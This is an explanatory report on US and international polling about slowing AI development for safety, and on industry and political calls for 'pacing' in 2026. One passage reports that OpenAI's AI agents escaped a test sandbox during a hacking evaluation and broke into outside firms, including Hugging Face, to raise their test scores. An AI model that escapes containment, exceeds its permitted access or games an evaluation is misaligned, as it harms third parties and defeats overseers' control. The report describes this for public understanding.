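# Putting AI safety before development speed: public support across parties and the costs and benefits of slowing down

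## What it means to put AI safety before speed

Putting AI safety before speed means accepting that artificial intelligence will improve or reach users more slowly, in return for more testing, better security and firmer limits on what AI systems may do. In US surveys, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents say they would accept this trade-off. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

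During development, a company trains a model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips until it acquires its abilities, and then tests it. Deployment begins when the company's own staff or the public put the model to use. A safeguard is any test, rule, security measure or limit meant to reduce the harm a model might do. Safeguards can apply before or after deployment.

AI could cause several kinds of harm. Criminals or hostile states could use a model to break into computer systems. Someone with little training could use one to help make a biological weapon. People could lose control of an AI system that pursues aims its developers never intended and evades their attempts to correct it. A system could cause an accident by making a mistake, such as misreading a scan or mishandling a power grid. AI could also replace workers faster than they can find other jobs. Researchers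 use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and "misalignment" to mean the failure to do so.

Cyberattack is the least hypothetical item on that list. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, an Anthropic model named Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. Defenders found those vulnerabilities first, but an attacker could use the same skill. Slowing frontier development would also do nothing about attacks that don't need a frontier model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes a laboratory experiment in which University of Toronto researchers modified a cheap, freely available AI tool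 to make a "worm", a program that spreads from device to device and changes its hacking strategy as it goes.

### Four ways to slow down

Someone who wants AI to slow down may want slower training of new models, later release of finished ones, slower adoption by users, or a full pause. A safeguard that affects one of these can have no effect on the others.

A model gains its abilities during training, so slower training slows progress at the frontier. The safeguards at this stage are caps on computing power or the rate of improvement, security around the machines that run the model, and inspection during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised to let outside evaluators examine training as well as finished models. Early inspection matters because a model can do damage inside the laboratory before anyone has decided to release it,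 as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

A company can also finish a model but delay its full release, by testing it before launch or by staging access so that a few trusted customers get it first. Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants companies to give new models to a US standards body 30 days before launch. Some of this was already happening by the summer of 2026, though not in an orderly way. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers, and that customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks because of export controls. Delaying release makes the public wait some weeks for a model, but work on the next one continues unless the developer also stops training.

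Slower adoption depends more on hospitals, employers, schools and ordinary users than on AI companies. Rules on where people may use AI, professional standards, and requirements that a person check a model's output can all slow adoption, and they mainly address accidents and job loss. Much of the slowness happens without any rule. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace. Anthropic ran into this when AI began to write code faster than its engineers could review it. Similarly, a drug trial that has to follow patients for years will take years, however good the model that designed the drug. In the same essay, Favaro and Clark say they would expect major changes in the economy even if models never improved again, because most organisations have barely begun to use the ones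 that exist. Stopping training would therefore not protect jobs by itself.

A full pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing some class of models, and that class can be narrow. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In a follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. A credible pause is hard to arrange. Favaro and Clark write that it would require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The laboratories would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

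Since the summer of 2026 the industry has preferred the word "pacing", which means continuing development at a deliberately limited rate so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the word let people sign up who would have balked at "pause" or "shutdown", and he complains that opponents immediately ignored the difference.

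### What a few months amount to

Whether six months is a long delay depends on how fast the technology is moving. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures this by how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. Anthropic reports that on software tasks its own models went from about four minutes (Claude Opus 3, March 2024) to an hour and a half (Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year later) and then twelve hours (Claude Opus 4.6, a year after that). Favaro and Clark put the current doubling time across the field at roughly four months, down from seven. The increase from an hour and a half to twelve hours is consistent with that, since it amounts to three doublings in twelve months.

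The length of software tasks that frontier AI models can handle doubles every four months, so it grows by about 19% during a 30-day review before launch, 2.8-fold during a six-month delay, and eightfold during a year's delay. These are rough estimates, and they don't measure how useful the models are to a bank or a hospital. Newer models are also reaching the limit of what the tests can measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is close to that limit.

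AI now does much of the work of building AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from struggling to write one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI developers. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Favaro and Clark suspect the true figure was somewhat lower.

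The worry is that AI progress will speed itself up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, each generation perhaps arriving sooner than the last. Favaro and Clark say that this has not happened yet and may never happen in full, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about how near it is. By September, though, Amodei was writing that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the doubling time is already shorter than four months, and a delay of any given length now covers more progress than the calculations above suggest.

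### How the calls to slow down reached the industry

In 2023 the pressure to slow down came mostly from outside the companies. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By the published count, 31,810 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The laboratories carried on, and the institute's *Statement* (2026) says the letter "was not heeded." Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at that time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

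A second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, went further. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right, but the companies did not lead this appeal either.

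That changed in June 2026. On 4 June, in the essay by Favaro and Clark, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In mid-July, Hassabis called for a US watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

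On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. They reached the open internet and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to try to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One of the models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but people in the industry were alarmed by the thought of a more capable system doing the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model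 training.

A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from going first. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and by early September it had more than 1,300 signers, according to Fortune (2026). The signers do not speak for the whole workforce. A tally that thezvi reproduces, using LinkedIn figures for staff numbers, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The seniority of some signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Amodei, partly made up for their small numbers.

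The requests grew more urgent over the next six weeks. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

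Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that companies must slow down, whereas the June essay had asked for the option to do so. His plan began with steps Anthropic would take alone and ended with international agreement. Altman and Musk said the same day that they agreed, and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis thought the details needed refining but called the direction correct (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

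President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, he called the warnings exaggerated and said the United States had to keep its lead over China, though he allowed that "we can put guardrails" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Sacks said he could not see what the laboratories see, but he doubted their motives, pointing out that they face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the calls as a bid to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. Both suspicions may be fair, but a company can have a commercial reason to want a slowdown and still be right about the danger.

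By mid-September 2026, the heads of four leading American developers had publicly backed a slower pace, and the president had refused to require one. Whether slower would be better still depends on what people want when they say that safety should come first, what would be lost by slowing down, and whether the added safety is worth the loss.

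## How voters choose between safety and speed

When pollsters make Americans choose between safety rules and faster AI development, roughly six to eight in ten choose the rules, usually including most Republicans. Campaigners and journalists often conflate this finding with two others, that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that most say they would support a pause. These are separate views, since someone who dislikes the pace of AI may still not want the government involved, and someone who wants strict testing of every new model may see no need for a pause.

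### Rules at some cost in speed

Gallup asked about the trade-off most directly, in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology. The survey asked whether the government should keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly, or develop those capabilities as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026) gives the fieldwork dates as 25 April to 5 May 2025.

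A forced-choice question like this one, which makes people pick between two stated options, is useful because it tests whether they would accept slower development in exchange for safety. But Gallup did not tell people how much slower AI would develop or ask which rules they had in mind. It also described the rules as something to maintain, so a person who dislikes new regulation could choose them comfortably. The sponsor is not an obvious source of bias, since a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead has little to gain from a poll in which voters accept slower progress.

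Most Americans also want the US to be ahead in AI, though many may not feel strongly about it. In the same survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% agreed that a global competition was already under way. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to Gallup's figure.

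Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the same sponsor in June 2026. The published summary, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust and training but has no new figure for the choice between rules and speed.

Other pollsters have worded the choice differently and still found majorities for caution. In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that made AI riskier. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% chose strict rules and 20% chose fewer, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans choosing strict rules. The lead is much smaller than Gallup's, probably because strict rules go further than existing ones and because innovation and competitiveness sound better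 than speed alone.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran together on 12–15 December 2025. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The 2025 Axios Harris Poll 100 asked about companies instead of government. In that poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress slowed, and 23% wanted speed despite the mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. The two answers account for all respondents in both polls, which suggests that undecided people had to pick a side.

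The lowest figure comes from Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants more government oversight of AI companies. Its *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 57% of voters want that oversight even if AI progress slows. If sponsors were tilting these results towards safety, an advocacy group's figure should be among the highest.

The AI Policy Institute takes a side too. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and the institute has a sister organisation for advocacy. Its June 2026 survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is still the most informative on policy, because it set several options against each other. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, using web panels that people volunteer to join, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

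Those voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The standards would require companies to build guardrails into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control. With no regulation, only users would be held responsible for illegal activity. Hardly anyone wants that, so the 70-point margin is a poor guide to how voters would settle a real dispute. Two questions with closer results are better evidence. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and federal proposals differ on that choice. They also preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a less strict approach by 68% to 20%.

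People agree more that AI needs safety rules than on who should write them. In Gallup's survey, 97% said that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 54% wanted the US government to write them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. More people trusted independent experts (72%) than the government (48%) to test AI systems. In the Fox News poll, the technology industry was the most popular single choice to oversee AI, at 28%, but state governments, Congress and the president together drew 61%. A similar share in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62%, preferred government-led standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones.

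### Whether AI is moving too fast

Many more polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, which is an easier question because it mentions neither a cost nor a policy. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults this question on 24–28 September 2026, about two weeks after the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the panel depends less on who volunteers than the AI Policy Institute's web panels do.

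Other surveys in 2026 mostly found similar results. In a January Fox News poll, 59% said AI was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found 63% and 2% among 5,119 adults in February. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% and 2% among 6,594 people on web panels in March.

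Part of the variation comes from how pollsters treat people with no opinion. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slowly, with nobody recorded as undecided. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, the figures were 65%, 22% and 1%, and about one person in eight gave no opinion. Excluding those people removes the apparent six-point drop in concern, since 74% of the rest said too quickly, slightly more than in the first poll.

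Only 1% to 8% of people think AI is moving too slowly, while about a quarter think its pace is about right. Even when a majority answers "too fast", the result doesn't show what people want slowed. A truck driver worried about self-driving lorries and a parent worried about runaway superintelligence can both give that answer, though the driver may want slower adoption and the parent slower training.

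Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast. These answers don't show whether people want development to slow down, because someone can be surprised by the pace and still be pleased about it.

The lowest figure for "too fast" comes from a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, an AI safety campaigner who had lost a race for Congress in New York. AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, so even when a large majority shares a view on AI, they may not vote on it.

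### Whether development should stop

About two-thirds of Americans support a pause on powerful AI when a poll asks only about the pause. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that does most tasks better than people, to last until the government had tightened the rules. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, including 36% who were strongly in favour, while 16% were against and 17% were not sure.

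The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, got a similar result from a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both, even though development cannot both stop and continue slowly, so some people seem to approve of whatever form of caution a pollster offers.

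In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Because voters had to accept or reject the whole package, the poll did not measure how many wanted the pause and how many wanted only the ban.

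Later that month the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence alone, meaning AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That condition adds people who would accept superintelligence if it were safe.

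Fewer voters support stopping AI development when they have another way to get safety. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proves such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The same pattern appeared in views on local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Support for a ban on building them was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails. The polls that find two-thirds support for a pause don't include a regulated alternative, so they are good evidence that Americans prefer a pause to doing nothing, but weak evidence that a pause is their first choice.

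### Where the parties differ

The table gives the percentage of each group that agrees with the statement. Rows are ordered from the smallest gap between Democrats and Republicans to the largest. A dash means the source gives no figure for independents.

| Survey | When and whom | Statement | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 78 | 82 | – | 77 | 5 |
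| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026, adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 65 | 71 | 59 | 66 | 5 |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025, adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80 | 88 | 79 | 79 | 9 |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026, adults | AI is moving too fast | 71 | 77 | 69 | 68 | 9 |
| Common Dreams (Data for Progress) | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68 | 72 | 70 | 63 | 9 |
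| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 43 | 34 | – | 54 | 20 |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64 | 76 | – | 54 | 22 |
| Change Research | March 2025, voters | Keeping the US lead over China is a worthwhile goal | 65 | 53 | 61 | 80 | 27 |

Republicans and Democrats have similar views on whether AI needs rules but differ widely on how much the race with China matters. Some of the small gaps may be due to chance, because the AI Policy Institute's sample included only about 339 Republicans, too few to establish a five-point difference. Republicans in that survey were more supportive than Democrats of measures related to national security, such as export controls (72% to 61%), which produced the widest party gap in the study. Democrats were somewhat more supportive of coordinating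 standards with allies (55% to 49%).

The AP-NORC poll found a similar division. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats put more on the environment. Typical Republicans therefore give up more of what they value when they choose safety over speed, but most still chose safety in Gallup's poll.

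The AP-NORC poll's 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI is developing too fast is harder to explain, because YouGov found gaps of only nine and five points in the spring. President Trump rejected a slowdown shortly before the AP-NORC interviews, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. But the two pollsters use different panels and questions, so the timing could be a coincidence. Even in the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast.

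Age is a less reliable guide to voters' views than party, because the surveys contradict each other. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people over 65 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred caution, compared with 74% of Generation Z. But Fox News and AP-NORC found younger people more worried than older people.

### How opinion has changed

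Few pollsters have asked the same question twice, and those who have mostly found steady demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has one of the best comparisons, because 1,241 people answered in both rounds. The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February–March 2026 and 68% in June–July, a change small enough to be due to chance. It went from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Only 8% in each round thought the government had done too much.

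Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond what chance would explain. Opinion on AI can therefore change quickly, but general support for more regulation was already high and hardly changed.

Change Research asked about the trade-off again on 3–7 April 2026, surveying 2,702 registered voters, up from 2,299 a year earlier. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority again preferred stricter rules. Republican support may have softened. In 2025 a majority in each party wanted stricter rules, but for 2026 Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The question was also harder in 2026, because it asked voters to weigh stricter rules against the lead over China, not just competitiveness in general.

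Feelings about AI itself have been less steady. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

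On the pace of AI development, AP-NORC's September figure of 64% is almost the same as Pew's 63% in February. The break-in at Hugging Face and the laboratory heads' appeal for a slowdown both happened between the two surveys, but neither seems to have shifted public opinion much. Differences between the two survey questions could, however, mask a modest change.

The largest change has been in whom each party trusts. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The share who doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Majorities in both parties still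 distrust both the government and the companies.

These surveys are all American. A conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between proposals with randomly varied features, allows some comparison with opinion elsewhere.

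## Why voters in both parties choose safety

People most want AI rules to put safety first when they see AI as risky and unpredictable and expect it to affect them badly. Whether they lean left or right makes little difference. The best evidence is a conjoint experiment that two political scientists in Sweden ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*).

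### What people chose in seven countries

Each participant read short passages on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. After each passage, they compared three pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in that setting, nine pairs in all. The rules would strengthen either people's safety from AI harms or AI innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write them, and they would apply either nationally or internationally. The researchers mixed these features at random, so if people picked the safety proposals more often, the safety aim itself must have been the reason.

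People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. The preference for safety was about four times as large as the preference for governments over companies, or for international over national rules.

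The preference is still much weaker than the 80% to 9% that Gallup found. Innovation is a more attractive alternative to safety than Gallup's option of speed with fewer rules. About 39% of participants also failed a strict attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. The experiment measured what people want AI rules to achieve and didn't ask anyone to accept a delay, so it supports the polls on safety and speed only indirectly.

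The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China the estimate pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). It became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights that make each sample resemble the national population, so a weak preference seems more likely than none. Even so, Chinese participants agreed more strongly than participants in any other country that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 for Americans.

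Across all seven countries combined, people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety by a wider margin. The researchers randomised the proposals but not people's fears, so they cannot show that fear of AI causes the preference. A naturally cautious person might both fear AI and favour safety.

Left-right ideology didn't change the choice between safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, which is not the same as asking Americans which party they support. Because they pooled the countries, they could also have missed a divide within one country.

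Social position mattered more. The effect of the safety aim was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, the people who write laws and run companies probably care less about AI safety than the people they answer to. Differences in knowledge of AI don't seem to explain the gap, because participants who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as much as everyone else.

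### Distrust, small benefits and lost jobs

Distrust of AI explains little of the majority's preference for safety rules. The published figures from the Gallup survey by Vigers and Lall imply that about 77% of people who trust AI to make fair decisions chose the rules, as did about 81% of everyone else. Distrust mostly helps to explain why so few people want speed. Among those who chose speed, 56% trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 30% of those who chose safety rules.

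Many people seem willing to use AI but want a human in charge who can overrule it, even when they accept that the AI is good. Quinnipiac University asked Americans who should read medical scans if an AI tool proved more accurate than a person. Only 3% wanted the AI alone and 14% a human alone, while 81% wanted both. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* similarly reports that 34% would let AI assist in hiring but not make the final decision.

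In the seven-country experiment, people who trusted technology firms were about as likely as others to say that AI needs regulation, but they were more willing to let the firms write the rules.

Low expectations may also explain why voters choose safety, since people who expect little from AI have little to lose by slowing it down. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe a national survey they ran at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025 in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Only 29% of Americans thought AI would make them more productive, with no difference between the parties, and 22% thought it would improve the economy. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life in 2026, medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm (57% to 16%).

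People who are optimistic about AI often want more regulation too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 83% of those who expected AI to be very bad for the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very good. Among people who use AI many times a month or more, 63% said too little in the summer survey, not far below the 71% of non-users. Pessimism about AI enlarges the majority who want more regulation, but there would probably be a majority without it.

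In a Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, but fewer fear for their own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of workers were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, including 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. If personal job fears were the main reason for choosing safety, Lundgren and Tallberg should have found a stronger preference for safety when AI is used in the workplace than in policing or warfare, but they didn't. Occupation had no significant effect on support for regulation either. Concern for other people's jobs may still matter a good deal, since Fortune reported that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said the government should make protecting workers a priority.

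Past job losses are a weak guide to future ones when AI is improving this fast, and new work at data centres is not much help to a copywriter who has lost her job. Some people nonetheless think the fear of losing jobs to AI is overblown. The Washington Times (2026) cites a December 2025 count by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, of about 12,700 jobs lost to AI and 119,900 created through data centres. Some companies had also begun to rehire writers and software engineers they had replaced too hastily.

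### Few signals from the parties

On unfamiliar issues, people often take their views from politicians they already support. Until recently, neither party gave its voters much guidance on AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump on eight issues, and AI regulation divided Democrats and Republicans least. The gap was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. People evidently divide by party on AI when a question names a politician.

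Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and that party made no significant difference after they adjusted for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. The adjusted result is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for ideology removes much of the effect of party.

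Politicians may have divided earlier than voters did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican officials were consistently less willing than Democrats to regulate AI, but by the second survey most of the Republicans supported regulation.

In mid-September 2026, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, effectively a tie (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Six weeks later, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates had nearly quadrupled their posts about technology since January. Republicans were caught between worried voters and a president who embraces the industry. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans will find it hard to turn against AI because that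 would break up their alliance with technology investors.

The lack of party signals helps explain why the majority for safety includes voters from both parties, but not why people wanted safety. If the parties take opposite sides, the majority could shrink even if no one becomes less afraid of AI.

### Family, faith and Big Tech

Many conservatives who want limits on AI see it as a threat to the family. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, quotes him in support of 33 principles that conservative, religious, union and progressive groups agreed on in New Orleans in January 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) opposes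 AI that supplants family or faith communities, exploits children's emotional attachment, or restricts religious practice. It also rejects legal personhood for AI.

Evangelical leaders make a narrower argument about superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, of the Congress of Christian Leaders, signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and wants AI tools that cure diseases to arrive quickly. But he objects to autonomous machines smarter than humans, which he calls dangerous, immoral and unnecessary (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

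Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is more concerned with the companies. When he announced a bill to test advanced models, he said the risks of Big Tech's products were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

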